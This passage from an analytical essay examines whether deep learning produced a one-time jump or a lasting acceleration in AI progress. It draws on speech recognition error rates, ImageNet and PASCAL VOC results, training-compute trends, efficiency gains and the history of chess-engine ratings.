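Only part of this improvement came from the swap of 2011. Later systems used new network designs, some of them from image recognition, and combined several networks in one recogniser. They also used neural networks for the language model. In its final combined form, Microsoft's 2016 system got 7.4% of words wrong with an older type of language model, which counts short sequences of words, and 5.9% with neural ones. (A revision the next year lowered this to 5.8%.) Deep learning improved the record by replacing one part after another,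 so the long fall in errors partly reflects a change in the pace of progress, not only a change in level.

The test may also overstate the improvement, because 36 of the 40 speakers in its Switchboard half appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight other conversations. Saon and colleagues warn that networks are "very good at memorizing speech patterns seen during training", so the networks might have scored better partly because they were trained on the same speakers.

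Speaker overlap is unlikely to explain the original gap. Seide and colleagues learned of the overlap only after their first paper, and they pointed out that the half of the 2003 test they had used shares no speakers with the training data. The network made about a third fewer errors on that half too.

The 2003 test also shows that the later progress was real. A single network from IBM's 2017 system got 10.2% of words wrong on the full test. Microsoft's best system of the older kind had got 18.6% wrong on half of it, and that half was easier for a recogniser trained on these data because the other half consisted of mobile phone calls. Errors therefore fell by at least 45% on a test that few people had tuned their systems for. But the same IBM network got only 7.2% wrong on the famous Switchboard half, so the Switchboard record makes recognisers look more accurate than they were on similar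 calls from other people.

A flaw in the scoring, however, hid some of the progress. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to check the official transcripts against the audio. Most of the corrections were to contractions. The script that prepared the official answers had always expanded "I'm" into "I am", even when the speaker said "I'm", so a single mistake on a contraction could count twice.

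Faria and colleagues then rescored six recognisers. Correcting the transcripts alone lowered each error rate by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. The error rate of IBM's record system fell from 4.4% to 2.7% with the corrected transcripts, and to 2.3% after further changes, such as leaving out hesitations and sounds like "uh-huh". Some of those further changes are judgement calls, but it is hard to object to correcting the transcripts.

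The correction matters far more for low error rates than for high ones. The fall from 14% to 4.3% is a 69% reduction. If bad transcripts also added about two points to the older systems' error rates, the real fall was from about 12% to 2.6%, a reduction of nearly 80%. Either way, the record error rate is now far below its level before deep learning.

### The disputed human baseline

Microsoft's 2016 result attracted the most attention because the company claimed to have matched human transcribers. Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard, but Microsoft's team traced the figure to a "personal communication" cited in a 1997 paper and could trace it no further. For a new estimate, the team added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly work of a commercial transcription company, where one person transcribed each recording and a second checked it. The transcribers'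 error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, and Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors on both. In the first version of the paper, the difference on Switchboard was about a dozen errors in more than 21,000 words.

IBM's team doubted that people were so inaccurate. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, listened to each passage three or four times, and a fourth, more senior transcriber then checked the results. The transcribers' error rates ranged from 5.1% to 5.6% on Switchboard, and the best of them got only 6.8% wrong on CallHome. IBM's own machine got 5.5% wrong on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, so IBM concluded that human parity was close on the first but "a distant dream" on the second. IBM attributed much of the disagreement about CallHome to omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers had left out 6.5% of the words in those calls, twice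 the share that the machine dropped.

Both estimates are probably sound measurements of different things. Microsoft measured transcribers doing routine work, while IBM measured good transcribers working very carefully. An earlier study of the 2003 test found the same pattern: disagreement between transcribers was 4.1 to 4.5% when they worked extremely carefully and 9.6% when they worked quickly.

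The results from 2022 favour the machine more clearly, at least on Switchboard. With corrected transcripts and relaxed scoring, the two best commercial transcription services that Faria and colleagues hired got 4.3% and 4.8% of words wrong, against 2.3% for IBM's system. Because people tend to leave out stutters and other words that add little meaning, Faria and colleagues also counted what share of the words in each transcript were correct, which does not penalize omissions. IBM's system was still ahead, with 98.1% against 97.5% for the best service. However, it had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into separate utterances, while the people had to work from whole calls. IBM's researchers also acknowledged that they had tuned their system on the test set itself.

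None of this affects the size of the fall from 14%. The human baseline matters for judging how much further the record error rate can fall, and the 5.9% figure was misleading for that purpose because machines have since gone well below it.

### ImageNet in 2012

The image recognition record has a much shorter history but a far more obvious break. The winning top-5 error rates, which Russakovsky and colleagues list up to 2014, were as follows:

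| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% |
| 2017 | Momenta and the University of Oxford | 2.3% |

AlexNet, the network that Alex Krizhevsky built at Toronto with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, cut the winning error rate by 36% in one year. Unlike the speech recognition comparison, this one is between successive records, so no stronger older system would shrink the gap. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every other team in the 2010 to 2012 contests got at least 25% of images wrong.

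The runner-up in 2012, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. This was slightly worse than the winning score of the year before, though the organisers had replaced some of the categories in between. Since all the teams took the same test, the runner-up's lack of visible progress is evidence against the idea that the 2012 images were easier or that faster computers had improved the whole field. The ten-point gap between first and second place is therefore a fairly direct estimate of what the new method added. It may slightly overstate the effect of deep learning in general, since the Toronto team was also unusually skilled at making such networks work.

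People quote AlexNet's error rate as either 16.4% or 15.3%, and both are correct. The team got 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's images, and 15.3% by adding two networks first trained on a much larger release of ImageNet, with about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. The team won the contest with the lower figure, but the higher one is a better basis for a trend because earlier winners did not have the extra images. The drop from 2011 is 36% with the higher figure and 41% with the lower, so the choice makes little difference to the size of the break. Clarifai's winning result in 2013 appears as both 11.7% and 11.2% for the same reason.

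Krizhevsky and his colleagues also tested a network on the images from the 2010 contest, which avoids the problem of changed categories. The network misclassified 17.0% of them. The 2010 winner's error rate was 28.2%, and the best published since then was 25.7%. The network therefore made 34% fewer errors than the best older method, close to the drop in the contest record.

Most teams that entered the contest in 2013 used deep networks, and nearly all did in 2014. This quick switch suggests that the people who knew the older methods best did not expect them to catch up. It also ended the comparison between old and new methods that makes the 2012 results so useful. Hardly anyone used hand-designed features from 2014 on, so later results don't show what the older methods could have achieved with two or three more years of work.

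ImageNet held only two contests before AlexNet, too few to establish an earlier trend. The results show that the record error rate dropped to a new level in 2012, but not how unusual such a drop was for image recognition. Progress did not then return to its old pace. The error rate fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015 than in 2012, so a single level shift doesn't describe the whole series.

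### Object detection on PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC, the smaller image contest that Davis mentioned, has a longer history. Its main task was harder than ImageNet's in one respect, because systems had to find every object from 20 categories, such as cats, bicycles and bottles, and draw a box around each. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped enough with the one a human had drawn. The score, mean average precision, combines the share of a system's boxes that are correct with the share of the real objects it finds, and averages the result over the categories. A perfect system would get 100%.

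The best score in the contest rose from about 17% in 2007 to 23%, 28%, 37% and 41% over the next four years, and stayed at 41% in 2012, the last year of the contest. By then the leading entries were complicated combinations of older systems. In 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley published a system called R-CNN that scored 53.3% on the 2012 test, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best.

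R-CNN put a deep network inside an older design, much as Microsoft had done in speech recognition. An existing program called selective search proposed about 2,000 regions in each picture that might contain an object. R-CNN stretched or squeezed each region to a fixed size, passed it through an AlexNet-type network, and gave the network's output to a conventional classifier for each category. An earlier system had used the same proposed regions with hand-designed features, which allows another comparison with most of the pipeline held constant. On the 2010 test, the earlier system scored 35.1% and R-CNN scored 53.7%.

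However, the network also had much more training data than its predecessors. Girshick's team trained it first on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs and then on the much smaller PASCAL collection, while the older detectors had mostly learned from the PASCAL images alone. Deep learning matched the older method in speech recognition with less data, but it used more data when it won in object detection. Some of the jump therefore came from ImageNet. It is hard to separate that part from the effect of deep learning, because a main attraction of deep networks was that they could learn features from one collection and reuse them on another.

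The size of the level shift also depends on whether R-CNN is compared with the plateau or with the earlier trend. R-CNN scored 12 points higher than the 41% of 2011 and 2012. But the best score had risen by about 6 points a year from 2007 to 2011, and a straight line through the 2007 and 2011 scores would have reached 53% in 2013, when the Berkeley team first released its results. The line is only a rough guide, because the test images changed from year to year. Compared with that trend, deep learning ended a two-year stall and brought the best score back to where it would have been without the stall.

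## The case that deep learning made progress faster

AlexNet cut errors on ImageNet by 36%, and over the next five years the winning entries cut the remaining errors by 86%. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, errors would have fallen by little more than a third over those five years. Figures like these are the main reason to think that deep learning sped up progress rather than causing only a one-time jump.

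### Halvings of error on ImageNet

Log error gives a convenient unit for the pace of a record, the number of times the error rate halves in a year:

halvings per year = log₂(earlier error rate / later error rate) / number of years

In the year before deep learning, from 2010 to 2011, the winning top-5 error fell by 9%, from 28.2% to 25.8%, or 0.13 halvings. From 2012 to 2017, it fell from 16.4% to 2.25%, an average of 33% or 0.57 halvings a year. Measured in halvings, the error fell about four and a half times as fast after 2012 as before.

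These rates leave out the step from 2011 to 2012, which is counted as part of the one-time jump. If the record error rate had gone back to falling at its old pace after AlexNet, it would have reached 10.5% in 2017. The actual rate was 2.2 halvings lower. The 2012 jump reduced the error rate by only about half a halving more than an ordinary year did, so by 2017 the faster pace had accounted for roughly four times as many halvings as the jump.

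The earlier rate is the weak point because it comes from a single interval. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, so the rate does at least describe the older methods alone. It may even be too high, because the best 2012 entry with hand-designed features did no better than the 2011 winner. From 2010 to 2012, the older methods therefore improved by only about 0.06 halvings a year.

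From 2013 to 2017, the yearly gains were about 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 halvings, so progress sped up until 2015 and then slowed.

### Switchboard before 2005 and after 2011

The speech record is less favourable to a change of rate. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives 43% as the error rate of a strong recogniser in 1995, 19.3% for Cambridge University's in 2000, and 15.2% for IBM's own in 2004, when the older kind of recogniser was at its peak. With the later records, and with 14% as the level in 2011, the rates are:

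| Period | Word error rate | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 0.23 |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 0.09 |
| 2004–2011 | 15.2% to about 14% | 0.02 |
| 2011–2017 | About 14% to 5.1% | 0.24 |
| 2017–2022 | 5.1% to 4.3% | 0.05 |

The first three figures come from different tests, so the early rates are approximate, but the record clearly improved much faster after 2011 than in the decade before. It had improved just as fast in the late 1990s with the older methods, so the size of the acceleration depends on which earlier period is used for comparison.

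Over a longer period, the acceleration looks more like a recovery. The 10% annual fall in errors that Moore started from in 2005 equals 0.15 halvings a year. A line that starts at a 43% error rate in 1995 and falls at that pace reaches 8.0% in 2011, when the record was around 14%, and 4.2% in 2017, when the record was 5.1%. Progress fell well behind this line during the 2000s, and deep learning made up most of the gap, much as it did on PASCAL VOC.

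### Why a new method could raise the rate

Hinton's remark in 2012 that neural networks scale well suggests a mechanism. Suppose that the error rate follows a power law in C, the amount of computation that goes into training a system:

error = a · C^(−k)

Taking logarithms gives log₂(error) = log₂(a) − k · log₂(C). Each doubling of computation then lowers log error by k, so:

halvings per year = k × doublings of computation per year

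A new method can raise k, so that each doubling of computation adds more accuracy. It can also give people a reason to double their computation more often. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite evidence that language models follow a power law of this kind over a very wide range of sizes, although that law describes how well a model predicts text, not its error rate on a benchmark.

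If this account is right, deep learning sped up progress partly by attracting money. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI quote estimates that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018. Over the same years, the US government's contract spending on AI rose from about $150 million to $728 million.

### Training compute before and after 2010

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system, is easier to compare across decades than money. Researchers count it in arithmetic operations. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 123 milestone systems, chosen for reasons such as heavy citation, historical importance or a large advance on earlier results. They counted only each system's final training run and expect most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about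 two.

From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, about as fast as chips improved. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, excluding some very large systems. The 95% confidence intervals, 17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months, are far apart, although the earlier period includes only 19 systems. Sevilla and colleagues found no sudden jump in compute where the two periods meet, so only the growth rate seems to have changed.

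They chose 2010 based on the history of the field, not by searching for the date that best fits the data. A date before AlexNet, the 2012 network with which many people would start the new era, is reasonable because researchers had trained networks on graphics processors years earlier, some earlier networks were just as deep, and the leading speech laboratories had already turned to deep learning by 2012. Starting the era in 2012 instead hardly changes the results. With the very large systems included, the doubling time before the break goes from 21.3 to 19.6 months, and the doubling time after it goes from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

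An earlier estimate, in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), was much steeper, with the computation used in the largest training runs doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, took more than 300,000 times as much computation to train as AlexNet. OpenAI later added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, so its data also show a break, but a sharper one. It attributed the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, and only partly to better chips.

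### How AlphaGo distorts the trend

AlphaGo Zero comes near the end of OpenAI's series, where a single point strongly affects the slope of a fitted line. It is also an odd system to compare with the others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its 2024 analysis *Training compute of frontier AI models* that most of the computation for AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master went into playing simulated games to produce training data.

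If OpenAI's trend had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run by the middle of 2020 would have been more than 500 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's. The largest that year, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was only 1.5 times as large. A trend line is therefore too steep to extrapolate if it ends with AlphaGo Zero, and too flat if it starts there. Epoch AI writes that the two Go programs "single-handedly warp the trend".

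The two programs distort a trend most when it is fitted only to record-setting systems, because an enormous system also prevents later, smaller ones from setting records. When Sevilla and colleagues left them out, the number of record-setting systems from 2016 to 2022 rose from seven to nine, and a straight line on the log scale accounted for 93% of the variation instead of 66%.

In their main analysis, Sevilla and colleagues gave the very large systems a separate trend, which starts in late 2015 about a hundredfold above the rest. They are not confident that these systems form a separate group. When they treat all systems as a single trend over nearly the same years that OpenAI covered, they get a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI had therefore described its period correctly, but its estimate was a poor guide to the following years.

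Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. This most recent rate is slower than OpenAI's but still far above the rate before 2010.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
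| Sevilla and colleagues, without the very large systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| OpenAI, largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

### Whether more computation meant faster progress

Faster growth in computation does not have to produce equally faster progress. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined results on more than 8,000 pairs of tasks and datasets into one index. They concluded that AI research output, which they also measured by papers and patents, has grown at roughly constant rates over long periods. In their model, output depends on computing power K and the number of researchers L:

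output = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

With an exponent of 0.2, doubling output takes 32 times as much computing power if the number of researchers stays the same. So if computing power doubles every two years, output doubles only every ten years.

Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, but the benchmark index doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI research has taken a growing share of all computing power, whereas their model assumes a constant share. As evidence, they point to the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processors, which rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If computing power for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did, output under the model's formula would double every two and a half years, close to the pace of the index.

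Their model is therefore compatible with an acceleration after 2010, although they emphasize constant growth. The index cannot show whether progress accelerated, because it begins in 2009 and has almost no data from before deep learning. It also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, which is different from doing better on old ones.

### The 44-fold gain in efficiency

Progress after 2012 came from more efficient networks as well as bigger training runs. Hernandez and Brown took network designs from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the operations. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much computation per pass. The computation needed had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, chip improvements at the traditional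 pace would have made the same training about 11 times cheaper.

The size of the gain depends on some details of training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its builders had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for shrinking the weight adjustments during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. The gain is large under any reasonable choice, and efficiency improved quickly on other tasks too. OpenAI reports that the Transformer, a network design from 2017, surpassed a translation network from three years earlier while using 61 times less training compute.

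Hernandez and Brown estimate that the "effective" compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of 300,000-fold growth in computation by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. Because their estimate uses OpenAI's figure, the problem with AlphaGo Zero affects it too.

Efficiency gains are weaker evidence than compute growth that the rate of progress changed, because the measurements start with AlexNet and there is no equivalent series for hand-designed features. A 16-month halving time is also not unusual. In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown show that integer-programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years without deep learning.

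### Catch-up towards a new ceiling

A sceptic can accept these figures and still deny that the long-run rate changed. Researchers can make many easy improvements in the first few years of a new method, so the record falls quickly towards the best that the method can do, and then the old pace returns. On this view, the apparent change in slope is a level shift spread over several years.

Developers had plenty of room to catch up with the available hardware. According to OpenAI, training runs mostly used one to eight graphics processors from 2012 to 2014, and 10 to 100 over the next two years. Epoch AI found that growth in the size of the largest training runs slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018. It suggests that experiments had until then been small compared with what the hardware allowed, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, though it is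 not confident in this explanation.

Speech recognition had a similar backlog of existing techniques that could be added to deep networks. By 2015, several groups could get error rates of 12 to 14% using deep networks in systems much simpler than the best older ones. IBM reached 8.0% partly by adding two of these techniques, speaker adaptation and the use of a strong older recogniser to label its training data. Adding them to a network could cut errors only once.

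As this objection predicts, record scores also improved more slowly on ImageNet after 2015 and on Switchboard after 2017. However, systems were by then running out of avoidable errors to fix on both tests, so the slowdown could come from the limits of the method or of the test.

### Gains on harder tasks

The usual reply is that progress moved on to harder tasks. Hernandez and Brown note that machines took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven years on ImageNet, but only nine months on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the time to reach human level depends on how hard the designers made the benchmark and which methods already existed when they released it. GLUE came out after years of work on deep networks, while MNIST dates from 1998.

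Harder tasks on the same kind of data give a fairer comparison, and the results are mixed. In the ImageNet contests, some teams also had to draw a box around the object they named. Russakovsky and colleagues report that errors on this task fell by a factor of 1.3 from 2012 to 2014, while errors in naming alone fell by a factor of 2.4. Those are rates of 0.19 and 0.63 halvings a year. In speech, *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* points out that Switchboard records each speaker through a separate microphone, so recognisers do not have to separate overlapping voices. Some late gains also came from combining several models, which typically cut errors by 1 or 2% but took two to eight times as much computation.

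The growth in language models' training compute is a better answer to the sceptic. It was about 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017, starting from a low level, and slowed to about fivefold a year around 2020, when the models reached the size of the largest AI systems. Part of the earlier growth was therefore catch-up, as Epoch AI argues. But even after the catch-up ended, compute grew much faster than the 1.5-fold a year of the decades before 2010.

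### Temporary or lasting

A long enough record would show whether a speed-up on a given benchmark was temporary or lasting. The line of log error would eventually return to its old slope if the speed-up was temporary, and would otherwise stay steeper. Neither ImageNet nor Switchboard had enough avoidable errors to last through the years after the catch-up, so this test doesn't work for them.

Fast progress on newer tests is also hard to interpret because methods keep changing. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. Some of today's pace therefore comes from this later change, and would not show that the acceleration of the 2010s lasted.

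Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that at the growth rate OpenAI reported, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from roughly $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, in five or six years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, even with much cheaper hardware. Growth slowed, but spending kept rising. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI, in *Data on AI Models*, attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

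The computing power that a dollar buys has grown much more slowly than training compute, by 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI. If AI companies stopped raising their budgets, training compute would grow at about that rate, which is almost exactly how fast it grew from 1952 to 2010. Records could then keep improving faster than they did before deep learning only if algorithms improved faster than they used to, or if each doubling of compute still raised accuracy by more than it did with the older methods.

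## The case that existing trends continued: chess, solvers, tabular data and early language tasks

Deep learning also entered fields whose records show no obvious break, and in some fields it did not achieve the best results for many years. Sarah Constantin made the most direct comparison across fields in her January 2017 blog post, *Performance Trends in AI*, where she collected scores over time and looked for a jump in the year when neural networks arrived.

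| Field | Jump with deep learning? | Constantin's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Yes | ImageNet results in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Yes | The switch to deep networks in 2011 |
| Strategy games | No | Roughly steady Elo gains in chess; the Go program AlphaGo used far more hardware and data than its predecessors |
| Language tasks | No | Steady progress on three tests |
| Machine translation | Unclear | Scores from different tests |
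| Arcade games | Unclear | No earlier systems to compare with |

### What the language tests could show

Constantin's conclusion about language came from three tests, only one of which allowed a comparison of results before and after deep learning. On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, programs improved at a roughly constant pace until they matched the average applicant, but none of them used deep learning. On a test of whether two passages mean the same thing, the best system used matrix factorization, an older statistical technique. On the third test, picking the sentence that answers a question, neural networks first appeared in 2014 and did not stand out from the best models of 2013.

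That is weak evidence, and it was out of date within two years, when networks pretrained on large amounts of text were setting the records in language understanding. Constantin had speculated that deep learning might suit images and sound better than symbols, because the networks of the time resembled the brain's sensory cortex. In 2017 her data were equally consistent with that idea and with the possibility that nobody had yet found the right way to train a network on text.

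She also corrected her post's claim that progress in image recognition was levelling off, after readers pointed out that she had judged it by raw accuracy. In a note added later, she wrote that ImageNet results improved roughly linearly in log error from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012. Even this probably understates the change, because the winning error rate fell several times faster after 2012 than in the year before deep learning.

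For handwritten digits, the log scale supports her original impression. The best error rate on MNIST fell from about 0.7% in 1998 to 0.4% five years later, then took about 15 more years to reach 0.21%. The pace dropped from 0.16 to 0.06 halvings a year. But the test has 10,000 images, so 0.21% is 21 mistakes, some of them on digits that people can't read either. There was also no switch to neural networks on MNIST around 2012, because LeCun's networks were already among the best systems in 1998.

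### The chess record before neural networks

Chess is a better test than language because its record is long and neural networks eventually came to dominate it. From 1984 to 2023, the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) ran thousands of games between programs and published their ratings. The highest rating rose from 1,631 Elo points at the end of 1984 to 3,573 at the end of 2020, an average of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of ordinary progress and found none up to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to about four years.

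That jump added 303 points to the top rating in 2008, when a program called Rybka 3 took first place and the association also began testing on a much faster computer. Deep learning played no part in the jump. AI Impacts quotes Grace, who concluded that both changes mattered. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points at the time, presumably from the new computer. But Rybka 3 also caused jumps on two other lists where the hardware had not changed.

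Those lists are the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT). According to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, their top single-processor ratings rose by 87 and 107 points in 2008. Either rise, added to the 120 points from the new computer, leaves roughly 80 to 100 of the 303 points unexplained. The new computer's four processor cores may account for most of the remainder, since CCRL and CEGT rated Rybka 3 76 to 79 points higher on four processors than on one.

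The top Swedish rating then hardly moved for four years. Extending the 1984 to 2007 trend gives a rating of 3,219 for 2012, close to the actual 3,221. The jump had brought four years of progress forward without any lasting effect. A straight line through the whole period hides this jump and plateau, as well as the slowdown from 57 points a year up to 2007 to 26 points a year from 2008 to 2019.

Some of that pace came from faster computers. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* rates Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, at about 3,400 points under tournament conditions and about 3,000 on a 1997 computer. The best program on the Swedish list in 1997 was rated 2,418. If the scales are comparable, better software added nearly 600 points over two decades and better hardware added about 400, which is close to Grace's estimate that each contributed about half.

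### AlphaZero and Leela

Early chess programs built around deep learning fell far short of the record rating. Constantin gives a rating of 2412 for Giraffe, which Matthew Lai of Imperial College London created in 2015. The best conventional programs had passed that level in 1997, and the top program on the Swedish list was rated more than 900 points higher.

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, a network that had learned chess by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish 8. Neural chess programs had therefore gained roughly 1,000 rating points in two years. Almost all of this improvement came while they were still weaker than the best program, so it didn't affect the record. A record can look smooth even while the method that will later set it is improving extremely fast.

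AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, which implies a lead of 100 Elo points, or about two years of progress at the usual pace. In another 1,200 games that started from popular openings, AlphaZero scored 61%, which implies a lead of 78 points. AlphaZero ran on chips that Google had designed for neural networks, while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, so the lead did not come from the method alone.

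The older method soon made up the difference. Stockfish 11, released in early 2020, still judged positions with hand-written rules, and its developers estimated that it was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten two years earlier. The estimate does not prove that it would have beaten AlphaZero, because gains against an older version of the same program may not carry over to other opponents.

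Results against Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project to rebuild AlphaZero, are more direct, and show that the best chess programs with and without neural networks were nearly equal for about two years. Before Stockfish adopted a neural network, it played Leela in four 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Each program won two, and neither scored more than 53.5 points, which is equivalent to a lead of 24 Elo points.

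### The network inside Stockfish

A conventional chess program searches through possible sequences of moves and assigns a value to the position at the end of each sequence. Stockfish's old evaluation combined concepts that chess experts had written into the code. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and kept the search. They had trained the network on millions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching some way ahead. Speech researchers had made a similar change in 2011, when they put a neural network inside an existing speech recogniser.

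The idea came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation and reuse the rest. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. A slower evaluation would leave less time to search. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that neural chess programs lose more strength on slow computers than conventional ones do, so the network would probably have been less useful on the machines of the 1990s.

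Before the release, the developers played the two evaluations against each other. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points over 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89 points over 40,000 slower games on eight, each with a margin of error of about two points. Stockfish 12, the first full release with the network, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. That gain includes other improvements the developers made after version 11.

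Even 130 points is less than three years of progress on the Swedish list. The effect on the record was smaller still on most lists:

| Rating list | Average yearly gain before 2020 | Gain in 2008 (Rybka 3) | Gain in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF | 54 (from 1984) | 303 | 44 |
| CCRL, one processor | 40 (from 2006) | 87 | 38 |
| CCRL, four processors | 37 (from 2006) | 106 | 37 |
| CEGT, one processor | 46 (from 2006) | 107 | 125 |
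| CEGT, four processors | 49 (from 2007) | 116 | 105 |

On three of the five measures, 2020 was an ordinary or slightly slow year. On the other two, that year's gain was 56 to 79 points above average, equal to between one and two years of progress. Rybka 3, which had no neural network, caused a larger jump on four of the five.

The lists disagree partly because they calculate ratings differently. According to rebel13.nl, the gap comes from the different rating programs that CCRL and CEGT use. The site also cites a suggestion from chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman that CCRL's program gives too much weight to draws. From 2006 to 2021, the best single-processor chess program gained 585 points on CCRL and 778 on CEGT. A jump in chess ratings can look about three times as large on one list as on another, even without a change in hardware.

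### Progress since 2020

A one-year comparison could miss a change in slope. In 2020, the old evaluation was about 90 points weaker than the network. By 2023, when the developers deleted it, the gap had grown to about 250 points, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Some of that growth probably occurred because the developers had stopped working on the old evaluation. But the growth also suggests that the network had more room for improvement, and that without the network the chess record might have begun to fall behind its trend.

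Progress showed no sign of stalling just before the switch, though. Version 11 was 50 points stronger than version 10, released a little over a year earlier. Progress hasn't been unusually fast since, either. Stockfish claimed a gain of about 80 points a year between version 7, from 2016, and version 14, from 2021. The four major releases since version 15, ending with Stockfish 19 in September 2026, gained at most 50, 46, 46 and 44 points. That is at most 186 points in about four and a half years, or 42 a year, about the same pace as CCRL and CEGT recorded before the network.

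Ratings on independent lists have risen more slowly. Stockfish was rated about 3,650 points on CCRL's main list in late 2026, roughly 100 more than the top rating in October 2021. On the Swedish list, the leader's rating rose only 13 points from 2020 to 2023, but the list may not have kept up with new releases. Its leader at the end of 2021 was still Stockfish 13, months after the clearly stronger Stockfish 14 came out.

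Chess is therefore good evidence against a large level shift, and it provides no evidence of a lasting acceleration. It is weaker evidence that the slope would have stayed the same with unlimited room to improve, because chess programs may be close to perfect play.

### Felten's straight line

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten used the chess record to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines at an accelerating pace. In posts for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, he noted that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades and chess algorithms had also improved exponentially, but Elo ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear growth in its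 design skill. Felten calculated that intelligence would then grow in proportion to T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth.

His premise also suggests why a new method might have only a small effect on the trend in chess. If each doubling of computation adds a fixed number of Elo points, a method that does the same work with a quarter of the computation gives a one-time gain equal to two doublings and doesn't change the slope.

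Some readers objected that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Converting each rating R into 10^(R/400) and comparing players by ratio instead of difference gives the same predictions, but it turns steady progress of 50 points a year into exponential growth of 33% a year. Constantin had made a similar point about games in 2017. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics but defended Elo as the natural measure because chess officials had chosen it long before this debate and divide players into classes 200 points wide.

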